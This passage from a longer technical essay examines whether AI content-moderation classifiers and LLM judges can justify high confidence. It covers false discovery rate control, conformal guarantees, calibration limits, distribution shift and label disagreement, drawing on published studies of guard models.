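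### From false flags to false discoveries

An operator who cares about precision can limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For m new items and a target α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α / m.
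3. Flag the k items with the smallest p-values.

If a classifier tests m items and flags those with p-values at or below t, at most about m × t allowed items are flagged by chance. If k items are flagged and t is k × α / m, then at most about k × α of those flags are false, which is a share of α.

The procedure doesn't work for every set of p-values, and conformal p-values are not independent. If the calibration items happen to have unusually low scores, all the new p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the FDR in this case.

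Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any unusual items. In large samples with three times as many new items as calibration items, a Fisher test designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gives one 20.5 percent of the time.

A strict target requires a very large calibration sample when violations are rare. Suppose a platform wants to catch 900 of the 1,000 violations among a million items with an FDR of 1 percent. The flagged items need p-values of at most 900 × 0.01 / 1,000,000, or 0.000009. Since the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), the platform needs at least 111,111 allowed items in its calibration sample, and at that size all 900 violations must score higher than every one of those items. Reviewers could save work by randomly sampling the platform's content and checking only the highest-scoring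 items, because mistakes further down hardly affect p-values this small.

Even then, an FDR of 1 percent does not guarantee 99 percent precision, because the FDR is an average over many days and a day without flags counts as zero. If nobody ever breaks a policy, the procedure can flag something on one day in a hundred and still have an FDR of 1 percent, even though every flag is false.

Conformal methods can also return a prediction set, which lists the labels that remain plausible for an item: violation, allowed, both or neither. A method with 99 percent coverage gives a set that contains the true label for 99 percent of items. This is an average over all items, so an operator can't conclude that a flag is 99 percent certain when the set contains only "violation".

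Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how misleading a coverage guarantee can be when applied only to the cases a model flags. They used a deep-learning model to predict which of several thousand molecules act against HIV, where only 3 percent do. The prediction sets had the promised coverage, but among molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80 percent were inactive at 90 percent coverage, and more than 35 percent even at 99 percent coverage.

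A method can have high coverage even when most of its discoveries are false, because a set with both labels can't be wrong and all the errors fall on the few molecules with a definite answer. For example, suppose a method names 12.5 percent of the molecules as active and returns both labels for the rest. If only a fifth of the molecules it names are active, it is wrong on 10 percent of all molecules, so its coverage is 90 percent, but 80 percent of its discoveries are false.

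Jin and Candès solve the problem by computing a p-value for each candidate from a labelled sample and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Across 100 random splits of the HIV data, the share of false selections was almost exactly the target. The method also found many more active molecules than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false selection. This comparison used targets from 11 to 30 percent, though, so it doesn't show how many molecules the method would find at 1 percent.

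### Accepting some verdicts and sending the rest to reviewers

A classifier can also abstain, deciding only the items it is confident about and leaving the rest to reviewers. Hu's tests showed that this lowers the error rate of the automatic verdicts, but they didn't establish an upper limit on that rate. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the confidence cut-off so that the expected error stays below a target.

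Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply the idea to LLM judges that decide which of two answers people would prefer. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which offsets any preference for the first position, and the method averages the two probabilities. Uncertainty is highest when the average is 0.5. On a labelled sample, the method then finds the highest uncertainty cut-off for which

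(wrong verdicts accepted + 1) / verdicts accepted ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the next verdict being wrong. For a target of 1 percent, the judge needs 100 accepted verdicts with no errors, 200 with one error or 300 with two. The earlier plans for checking flags required 299 with no errors and 473 with one. Those plans are stricter because they give 95 percent confidence about the classifier being checked, whereas this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples.

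Badshah and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "regardless of the model's intrinsic capability", but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 percent of items and its uncertainty score is random. Whatever the cut-off, 20 percent of the accepted verdicts will be wrong, so a judge with a target error rate of 10 percent should abstain on everything. But in about 11 percent of calibration samples (0.8^10), the judge happens to be right on all ten items with the lowest uncertainty. That satisfies the formula, so the judge will issue verdicts that are wrong twice as often as the target allows.

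The usual proof for conformal risk control assumes that the controlled quantity moves in only one direction as the cut-off rises, but in this method it can go up or down. The method may work well with an informative score, but it doesn't offer a guarantee that holds however poor the score is.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bases its guarantee on the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which guards against calibration samples that look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues object that such methods reject many items that the judge would have decided correctly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reduces these rejections by giving uncertain items a second kind of evaluation before the judge abstains. The share of wrong verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

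In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a judge choosing among several answers first produces a shortlist that contains the human choice with high probability. It picks a single answer only if that answer passes a further test, and otherwise abstains or hands the decision on.

In content moderation, a limit on errors across all verdicts means little, because most verdicts are easy decisions to leave an item up. The classifier in the worked example is right on about 99 percent of items even though most of its flags are false. An operator should therefore apply the limit to the flags alone.

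### What the guarantees assume and average over

The proofs assume that calibration items and new items are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one unchanging stream satisfy this, but calibration items from March and new items from June may not, because people may write about different things in June.

The first method's limit on false flags still holds when users reword violations to get a low score, because the limit concerns only allowed items. But such rewording lowers the classifier's sensitivity and can break guarantees that depend on a labelled sample of violations.

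Even when the items are exchangeable, coverage is an average over items. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that easy prompts may have more coverage than stated and hard prompts less. It also states that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every item from a finite sample without strong assumptions.

As with precision, the average can hide a failure in one language. If a language makes up 2 percent of the platform's content, a classifier can wrongly flag 40 percent of allowed items in that language and 0.2 percent in the others, and still stay within an overall limit of 1 percent.

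An operator can calibrate each language separately by comparing new items only with allowed items in the same language. Labeling 99 allowed items for each of the 600 combinations of policy and language discussed earlier would require 59,400 labels. This is a third of the number needed to test precision, and allowed items are much easier to find than flags. But the labels would guarantee only a limit on false flags, and that limit would hold only on average over calibration samples.

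### Why one item's probability has no narrow interval

A reader who sees a score of 0.99 on a message may want to know how far off it could be. Ideally, the answer would be an interval for the message's true probability, such as 0.97 to 1. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, examines whether any procedure can provide such intervals without assumptions about the data. The interval must contain the true probability at least 95 percent of the time, on average over new items, for every possible distribution.

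Barber's first theorem applies when each exact item has zero probability of recurring. In that case, the interval must also contain the item's label (1 for a violation, 0 for an allowed item) at least 95 percent of the time.

Two imaginary platforms show why. On the first, every message has a 50 percent chance of being a violation. On the second, half of the messages have a probability of 1 and half have a probability of 0, but nothing visible distinguishes them. If each message occurs once and gets one label, labelled samples from the two platforms look the same. A procedure that works on both must therefore give intervals that reach 0 or 1 even on the first platform, where the true probability is always 0.5.

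The second theorem gives the shortest possible average length of such an interval. If every item has the same true probability, let t be that probability or 1 minus it, whichever is smaller. For α below 0.5, the minimum length is

1 − α / (2t) if α is less than t, and t / (2α) otherwise

| True probability of a violation | Minimum average length, 95% interval | Minimum average length, 99% interval |
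|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The size of the labelled sample doesn't appear in the formula, so more labels can't make the intervals shorter than this minimum. Even for items that are violations 99 percent of the time, a 99 percent interval must on average cover half of the scale. Barber also constructs a procedure that approaches the minimum when the probabilities can be estimated well, so the bound can't be improved in those cases.

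Some items recur, such as spam that thousands of accounts post word for word. For most messages, though, an operator can either make assumptions about how similar messages behave or settle for the violation rate in a group of messages.

*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) extends this result to calibration. Its theorem covers rescaling methods, such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling, that always give different raw scores different new scores. No such method can guarantee, for every classifier and every distribution, that its calibration error shrinks to zero as the labelled sample grows. If one could, a developer could put a narrow interval around every rescaled score, which an extension of Barber's theorem rules out. In practice, when nearly every item has its own score, the developer has no group of items with the same score in which to count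 violations.

Histogram binning creates such groups. Gupta and colleagues prove that with B bins, the following limit holds for all bins at once with probability 1 − α:

error in a bin ≤ √(2V × ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 × ln(3B/α) / N

Here N is the number of labelled items in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. Suppose there are ten bins, α is 0.05, and 99 percent of the labelled items in the top bin are violations. With 1,000 labels in that bin, its score is within 3.0 percentage points of the true rate, and with 10,000 it is within 0.5 points.

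The theorem shows that whether Platt or temperature scaling works well depends on the particular classifier and content, so a developer can't assume in advance that either will. In Hu's tests, temperature scaling did reduce the measured calibration error of every ranked model on held-out items.

Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the labels, also avoids the theorem because it gives all scores on one step the same value. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses it to obtain a distribution-free guarantee for any fixed score. The guarantee concerns how often a model repeats its own answer, which is easier to measure than how often it is right, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would get a high score. The guaranteed error also shrinks slowly, at roughly the sixth root of the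 sample size, so halving it takes about 64 times as much data.

### Tests on LLM judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around the ratings that LLM judges give to texts and uses each interval's width to measure uncertainty. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends such intervals to several judges working together.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested a similar method on 240 machine-written summaries from the SummEval dataset. Four judges rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. In each of 20 random splits, half of the ratings were used for calibration and half for testing. The goal was to produce sets of ratings that contained the average human rating, rounded to a whole number, 90 percent of the time.

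| Criterion | Coverage across the four judges | Average number of ratings in the set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 93 to 96% | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Coherence | 93 to 97% | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Consistency | 94 to nearly 100% | 4.5 to 5.0 |
| Fluency | 97 to 100% | 4.8 to 5.0 |

Every combination of judge and criterion met the target, but often with sets so large that they were almost useless. A set of all five ratings always includes the right one but gives no information about the summary.

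Gupta and Kumar recommend using the width of the set to decide which summaries a human should check. Across all criteria, width correlated with the judge's error at 0.58. Within a single criterion, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.34, so much of the overall correlation seems to come from differences between criteria.

The width of the sets is also less informative because of how they are built. For each judge and criterion, the set includes every rating within a fixed distance of the judge's own. If that distance is 2, a rating of 3 gives a set of five ratings and a rating of 5 gives a set of three, regardless of how hard the summary was to assess. The sets might be more useful if the distance varied from item to item.

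Badshah and colleagues tested *SCOPE* with four judges on samples of 2,000 answer pairs from human preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, again using half of the pairs for calibration and half for testing. With a target error rate of 10 percent, the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong averaged between 9.7 and 9.9 percent over 1,000 random splits. These averages were so close to the target that many individual splits probably exceeded it. The targets ranged from 5 to 25 percent, so these tests can't support a 99 percent claim.

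### When new items differ from the calibration items

Both studies split a dataset at random, which makes the calibration and test items exchangeable, as the method assumes. The results therefore confirm that the method works when this assumption holds, but they don't show how it performs when the assumption fails.

The false-positive rate can rise well above its target if an agent takes on more computer-security work, as in the earlier example. Suppose that at the threshold chosen for a 1 percent false-positive rate, the classifier flags 0.2 percent of allowed routine transcripts and 16.2 percent of allowed security ones. If security work grows from 5 to 20 percent of allowed transcripts, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4 percent. The p-values don't reflect this increase, because the operator computes them from the old sample.

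Weighting can repair the error if the operator knows how the mix has changed. Each calibration item gets a weight w equal to its kind's share among the new items divided by its share in the calibration sample. A security transcript counts as 0.20 / 0.05, or 4 items, and a routine one as 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. The p-value becomes

p = (weight of the new item + total weight of calibration items that score at least as high) / (weight of the new item + total weight of all calibration items)

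*ConfHit* (2026) credits extensions of this kind to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) for single p-values and to Jin and Candès (2023) for testing many items at once. The operator needs no new labels, because unlabelled items are enough to estimate the mix.

However, the repair makes the calibration sample less informative. With 94 routine and 5 security transcripts, the smallest possible p-value for a new security transcript rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. An operator who flags only p-values of 0.01 or below could never flag a security transcript, however high its score.

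Gupta and colleagues prove that weighting also works for binned scores. If the weights are known exactly, the upper limit on the calibration error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In the example this ratio is 4.75, so the limit is about 23 times as high. The limit shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so bringing it back down would take about 500 times as many labels. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. If the operator has to estimate the weights, the guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity, and only if the estimates converge on the true weights.

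Weighting also assumes that the mix of items has changed but any given item is as likely to be a violation as before. A new policy or a new meaning for an old phrase makes that assumption false. If the calibration sample contains no items of a certain kind, there is nothing to weight, so the operator has to label some.

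## The view that confidence does not carry over to new inputs

A classifier's confidence figure is based on how well its verdicts matched human labels on one collection of items. Sceptics hold that the figure cannot be relied on for any other collection until someone repeats the comparison there.

Those who hold this view argue that the other views all assume that results from old items carry over to new ones. An operator who relies on calibrated scores assumes that items scored 0.99 will be violations as often next month as they were in the labelled sample. An operator who relies on measured precision assumes the same of flagged items as a whole, and conformal guarantees require old and new items to be exchangeable. But users react to the news, pick up new slang and reword what the classifier blocks. Platforms also amend their policies, and developers replace the chatbots whose answers a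 guard model checks.

New kinds of input affect high confidence figures the most. Suppose 99 percent of a classifier's flags are correct, and then a new kind of content appears that makes up 2 percent of the flags, and half of those flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.98 percent. If only 80 percent of the flags had been correct at first, the share would have risen from 20 to 20.6 percent, which hardly matters.

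An operator may not be able to tell from the scores that a classifier is doing badly on new inputs. The classifier computes each score from the item alone, and it can return 0.99 for a kind of content on which it is usually wrong. Sceptics therefore need to show only that nobody knows how well the classifier does on new inputs, not that it does badly.

### Three kinds of change

New items can differ from the labelled sample in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

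| What changes | What stays the same | What an operator needs to correct the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What violations look like, and what allowed items look like | An estimate of the new prevalence |
| Kind of content | The policy | Labels for the new kind of content |
| Policy | The content | New labels under the new policy |

Statisticians call these label shift, covariate shift and concept shift. A change in content can spoil calibration even when every item would have received the same label before, because different items now receive a score of 0.99. *UniGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes "content-unseen" inputs, where the format is familiar but the subject or type of violation is new, from "policy-unseen" inputs, which a guard must judge under a policy missing from its main training data.

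These three changes often happen together. During an election, for example, a platform may enforce a temporary rule on election claims and receive more violations than usual, involving candidates who were unknown when the developer collected the labelled sample.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A change in prevalence alone is the least serious of the three, because an operator can calculate its effect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with a given score is a violation are

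odds = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often violations get that score than allowed items do. If violations still look like the old violations and allowed items like the old allowed items, this ratio stays the same when π changes. An operator can therefore divide out the old prevalence and multiply by the new one, π′:

new odds = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

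Here s is a score calibrated at the old prevalence. On balanced data π is one half, so the last divisor is 1. At a new prevalence of 1 percent, a score of 0.99 gives odds of 99 × 1/99, or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.50. At 0.1 percent, it gives the probability of 0.09 calculated earlier.

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
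| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

When 0.1 percent of items are violations, an item must have a balanced score of about 0.99999 to have a 99 percent chance of being a violation.

The correction keeps the items in the same order, so an operator who only wants to flag the right ones can move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. Scores can also become too low, as in an example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* where the share of positive cases changes to 35 percent.

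The operator still has to know the new prevalence, which is hard to estimate when violations are rare. If the estimate is 1 percent, a balanced score of 0.99 becomes 0.50. If the true prevalence is 0.5 percent, the correct figure is 0.33, and if it is 2 percent, 0.67. An operator whose estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction can say little more than that the item has roughly even odds of being a violation.

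Sceptics can also object that prevalence rarely changes alone. Harmless items usually look like violations less often on a platform than in a benchmark, so the likelihood ratio differs too, and a score corrected only for prevalence may be too low or too high.

### New kinds of content

Researchers worried about calibration on unfamiliar data before guard models existed. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on data unlike its training data. According to the summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up.

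More recent tests cover the classifiers that protect language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 public datasets, using a language model's internal activations as input. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.6 percent of the time. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2 percent, so ranking errors became 22 times as common.

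The detectors had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so any clue to a prompt's source, such as email formatting, was also a clue to its label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6 percent of the time. These results concern ranking, not calibration, but Fomin also found that accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on datasets missing from the training data. If a detector's accuracy falls but its scores stay as extreme as before, it becomes overconfident.

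Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration directly, for nine guard models on twelve datasets. The average ECE of a guard ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 percent on prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 percent on responses. The averages conceal much larger differences between datasets, as these four guards show:

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation (31% unsafe) | XSTest (44% unsafe) | HarmBench prompts (100% unsafe) | Average of seven prompt datasets |
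|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 20.5% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 15.7% | 18.6% | 59.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 8.8% | 16.1% |
| WildGuard | 33.8% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 14.4% |

The original Llama Guard is the best calibrated of the four classifiers on the first dataset and the worst on the third, while WildGuard is poorly calibrated on the first and well calibrated on the third. An operator who chose between these two classifiers using only one of those datasets could easily pick the one that is worse calibrated on the other dataset.

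These differences don't all come from the content. The share of unsafe prompts varies from 13 to 100 percent across the seven datasets, and a score calibrated at one prevalence can't be calibrated at another. The policies also differ. Some HarmBench prompts ask for copyrighted text, and a guard with a narrower policy may be right to pass them. Liu and colleagues therefore compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", not the specific categories. Their results show that calibration varies greatly between datasets, but can't show how much of the variation comes from content, prevalence or policy.

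A test on responses from ten chatbots comes closer to isolating the effect of content. Liu and colleagues split responses to one collection of adversarial prompts by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5 percent on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 percent on responses from Solar. Each group has only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples inflate the ECE. If 45 responses fell evenly into five confidence bins with a true accuracy of 80 percent in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 11 percent, but not one of 49 percent.

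Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on responses from one family of models work poorly on responses from other families. Llama Guard's developers trained it on responses from Llama models, which fits its low ECE on Llama 2. But WildGuard's ECE still ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 percent, even though it was trained on responses from a more varied set of models, so variety in the training data doesn't seem to be enough. Calibration was also generally worse on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones.

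One reason may be that some guards react to the prompt when they should judge only the response. *Safety Reconstructed* paired the same 250 safe responses with both safe and unsafe prompts, and had several guards judge only the response. Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the responses when the prompts were unsafe, and WildGuard flagged 31 points more. For such guards, a change in what users ask would alter the error rate on responses even if the responses stayed the same. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, hardly changed their verdicts.

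### The same judge in three offices

LLM judges have the same problem. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI office assistants that draft email replies and can look up memories of earlier emails. An LLM judge decided whether each draft broke a rule, for instance by revealing private information. To check the judge, a person labelled 855 pairs of drafts, one written with memory and one without.

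The emails came from an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar's office and a real mailbox from the energy company Enron. The published counts for the drafts written with memory give the following rates:

| Office | Drafts | True violations | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron | 186 | 10% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Medical practice | 417 | 25% | 17% | 0.67 |
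| Registrar | 252 | 21% | 29% | 0.47 |

Prevalence can't explain the differences in precision, because the office with the fewest violations has the highest precision. The judge produced more false positives in some offices than in others. In one case, a student asked about his graduation, the assistant answered from the student's own records, and the judge labeled the answer a breach of confidentiality. Across all offices, about half of the disagreements between judge and human arose because the judge treated normal office work as a violation. In another 19 percent, the judge cited information that the draft didn't contain.

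The judge's error rate also depended on the assistant it was checking. In the registrar's office, the judge wrongly flagged about 1 percent of allowed drafts when the assistant had no memory and 29 percent when it had memory, although the judge and the incoming emails were the same. Drafts written with memory probably contain more personal details, which give the judge more to flag. A developer who measured the judge's specificity before adding memory to the assistant would have found about 99 percent, but it would have dropped to about 71 percent afterwards.

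Al-Tawaha and colleagues report a pooled agreement of about 91 percent on whether memory caused a violation, but 80 of the judge's 161 positive verdicts on this question were wrong. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now an old model. A current one may make fewer such mistakes, but only a new audit could show that.

### Calibration borrowed from other data

A correction that someone else has fitted may do little for an operator who has no labelled data. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 percent. This overstates the benefit on new data, because the average includes XSTest itself, where the ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percent. On the other six prompt datasets, the average fell from 29.8 to 29.1 percent.

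When the guards classified responses, the borrowed temperature reduced the average ECE of eight of them by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The ninth, MD-Judge, did worse on all four response datasets, and its average ECE rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. Liu and colleagues list MD-Judge among the guards that were not overconfident, so a temperature that lowers its confidence would worsen its calibration.

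A temperature that suits one dataset can help little or do harm on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a guard gives many items a score of 0.99, and 95 percent of them are violations in dataset A but only 70 percent in dataset B. The right temperature is about 1.6 for A and 5.4 for B. Applying A's temperature to B lowers the scores to 0.95 and reduces the error only from 29 to 25 percentage points. Applying B's temperature to A lowers the scores to 0.70 and raises the error from 4 to 25 points.

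Temperature scaling works far better when the fitting data match the test data, as they did in Hu's tests. Liu and colleagues report that a temperature fitted on just 100 items from WildGuardMix worked better on that dataset than the one fitted on XSTest.

They also tried two corrections that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats its answer as a bias to remove from all other answers. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by at most about 3 points, but raised it for WildGuard from 14.4 to 24.1 percent.

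WildGuard's result comes from its rating of a single space as safe with a probability of 99.5 percent. That rating is sensible, since an empty message is harmless, but the correction treats it as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 99.5/0.5, or 199. A prompt with an original unsafe probability of 0.5 percent therefore ends up at 50 percent. With the correction, WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose to 58.7 percent on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe.

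Batch calibration adjusts a guard's confidence using its average answer on a batch of new, unlabelled items. It did worst on datasets where every prompt was unsafe, raising WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on one of them from 4.4 to 25.2 percent. If a guard flags nearly everything in a batch, the batch may be full of violations or the guard may be biased, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

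### A new policy

A change of policy can make a classifier's confidence inaccurate even when the items and their scores stay the same. Suppose a platform that bans pictures of violence decides to allow them in news reports. Of 1,000 items with a score of 0.99, 990 broke the old rule. If 150 of those 990 are news reports, only 840 items break the new rule, so a score of 0.99 now corresponds to a violation rate of 84 percent.

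The prevalence correction doesn't solve this, because it lowers the odds for news reports and for all other pictures by the same factor. The operator needs new labels. When a platform only loosens a rule, reviewers need to recheck only the items they had labelled as violations, and when it only tightens one, they need to recheck only the items they had allowed.

An LLM judge can apply a new rule as soon as someone adds it to the prompt, but its accuracy on the old rules is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new one. The judge in the office study received all its rules in a single prompt, and its precision still varied widely between them:

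| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidentiality | 61 | 95 | 0.39 |
| Authorisation | 55 | 26 | 0.68 |
| Appropriateness | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 33 | 8 | 0.80 |

The figure for appropriateness is uncertain because it rests on only 15 flags, but the gap between confidentiality and consistency is far too large to be due to chance. A company that had tested the judge only on consistency and then added a confidentiality rule would have expected one in five flags to be false, when in fact three in five of the confidentiality flags were.

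### Whether better guards solve the problem

Developers can reply that poor calibration on new data is a fault of particular guards. Most guards learn to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and so can rely on any fragment of text that happened to separate the two in training. LLaDA-Guard, the model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, works differently:

1. It hides some of the words in the text under review.
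2. It estimates how probable the hidden words are if the text is unsafe, and how probable they are if it is safe.
3. It subtracts the second log-probability from the first and applies σ to the difference, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Because every hidden word contributes to the score, a single suspicious phrase should have less influence. Across seven datasets not used in training, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 followed with 0.095, WildGuard with 0.109 and the largest Qwen3Guard with 0.138.

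This is progress, but it doesn't refute the sceptics. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across the seven datasets, and it had the lowest ECE on only one of them. Its score also assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so an operator has to correct it for prevalence. *Safety Reconstructed* covers only English text with two labels and warns that its results don't guarantee robustness to all distribution shifts or to future safety policies.

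The figures are also hard to compare across studies. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE on ToxicChat of 14.5 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8 percent for WildGuard. *Safety Reconstructed* gives 7.7 and 8.0 percent for the same guards on a dataset of the same name. The results may differ because the studies gave the guards different instructions, used different versions of the data or calculated ECE differently. An operator whose set-up differs from both studies can't assume that either result applies.

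*Safety Reconstructed* also measures the rate of overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90 percent confidence. LLaDA-Guard's rate is low, and Qwen3Guard's is much higher. Llama Guard 4's average ECE of 0.127 is less than one and a half times LLaDA-Guard's, but its average negative log-likelihood is about five times as high (1.69 compared with 0.33).

The overconfident error rate is closer to what an operator wants to know before automating a penalty, but it is measured over all items, not just the confident verdicts. If the rate is 2 percent, a guard that is confident about 40 percent of items gets 1 in 20 of its confident verdicts wrong, while a guard that is confident about 90 percent gets about 1 in 45 wrong. The 0.9 cut-off is also too low to test a claim of 99 percent confidence.

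### Fresh samples and drift checks

A more practical reply is to have reviewers label a random sample of each week's flags. The precision they find then applies to that week's content and policy, whatever has changed since the developer's tests.

Regular checks can use far fewer than the 299 flags needed to establish a precision of 99 percent, because it is easier to detect a large drop in precision than to prove that precision is high. For example, reviewers could check 50 random flags a week and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong.

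| True precision | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 90% | 89% |

If precision stays at 99 percent, a false alarm will occur about once in 72 weeks. A drop to 90 percent will probably cause an alarm in the first week, and a drop to 95 percent within two or three. A drop to 98 percent could go unnoticed for months, although it doubles the number of wrongly flagged items. The operator can pool the weekly samples to look for smaller changes, but only if precision stays roughly constant over the period.

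The operator can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores. A few hundred recent items are enough to refit the two parameters of Platt scaling. The sample has to include unflagged items if the operator wants calibrated scores below the threshold.

Drift checks compare new items or their scores with those from an earlier period and need no labels. If a platform normally flags 1.09 percent of items, chance variation on a day with 100,000 items is about 0.06 percentage points in either direction. A flag rate of 1.2 percent would therefore stand out within a day. The operator could not tell from the rate whether there were more violations or more false alarms, so reviewers would have to look at a sample.

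A drift check that finds no change is weaker evidence than one that finds a change. The check can't detect a change of policy that leaves the items the same, and it can miss a small new group of items on which the classifier is confidently wrong. Operators can use drift checks to decide when to take an extra sample, but not to replace the regular samples.

### When nobody may read the inputs

Some operators can't take fresh samples because their contracts or privacy rules forbid staff to read what users write. As a substitute, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained "correctness models" on only public labelled data to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is right. These models could then assess verdicts on private messages without anyone reading them.

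They tested the idea on three guards and 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time as Fomin did. Averaged over the datasets, the guards were right on 58 to 69 percent of items, and assuming that every verdict is right gives an ECE of 0.31 to 0.42. The best-calibrated outside correctness model reduced the average ECE to 0.206, which means that its estimates, as distinct from the guards' own scores, were off by about 20 percentage points. That error is too large to support a claim of 99 percent.

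The estimates were more useful for ranking verdicts. With the best pairing, the guard was right about 37 percentage points more often in the fifth of verdicts with the highest estimates than in the fifth with the lowest. If an operator accepted verdicts from the highest-ranked down and stopped when 10 percent of those accepted were wrong, they could have accepted 24 to 36 percent of all verdicts using the best rankings, depending on the guard.

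However, Faulkner and colleagues could find that stopping point only because they knew the true labels of the test datasets. An operator with private messages would have to guess it from other data. The researchers advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production and don't offer the method as a replacement for direct measurement. The operator can still send the lowest-ranked verdicts to a stronger classifier, but has no measured error rate to report for the rest.

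## Whether there is a true label to be confident about

Every figure so far treats the reviewers' label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explicitly assumes that reviewers never disagree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. In practice, reviewers disagree on far more than one item in a hundred, so whether 99 percent confidence is justified depends on what counts as the true label.

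On the textual view, the written policy determines whether an item is a violation, and reviewers can get it wrong. On the panel view, an item is a violation if a defined group of reviewers would decide that it is, and the policy only guides them.

Each view suits some rules. An agent in ScopeBench that submits the forbidden secret code has broken the rules whatever anyone thinks of it. It is harder to say what could make a post "rude" apart from people's judgment. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, the full policy of the social network Bluesky (about 3,000 words). Gemma4 often labelled posts rude that qwen3.5 labelled safe. In these cases gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and qwen3.5 the exceptions to it, so both verdicts had some support in the policy.

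On the textual view, a calibrated score of 0.99 means that 99 in 100 such items break the policy. On the panel view, it could mean that a panel would vote against 99 in 100 such items, or that 99 in 100 reviewers would vote against this one. These two readings can give very different scores. Suppose 60 percent of all possible reviewers consider a message a violation. The correct score for that message is 0.60 if one randomly drawn reviewer decides the label, 0.65 if a majority of three decides it, and 0.98 if a majority of 101 does.

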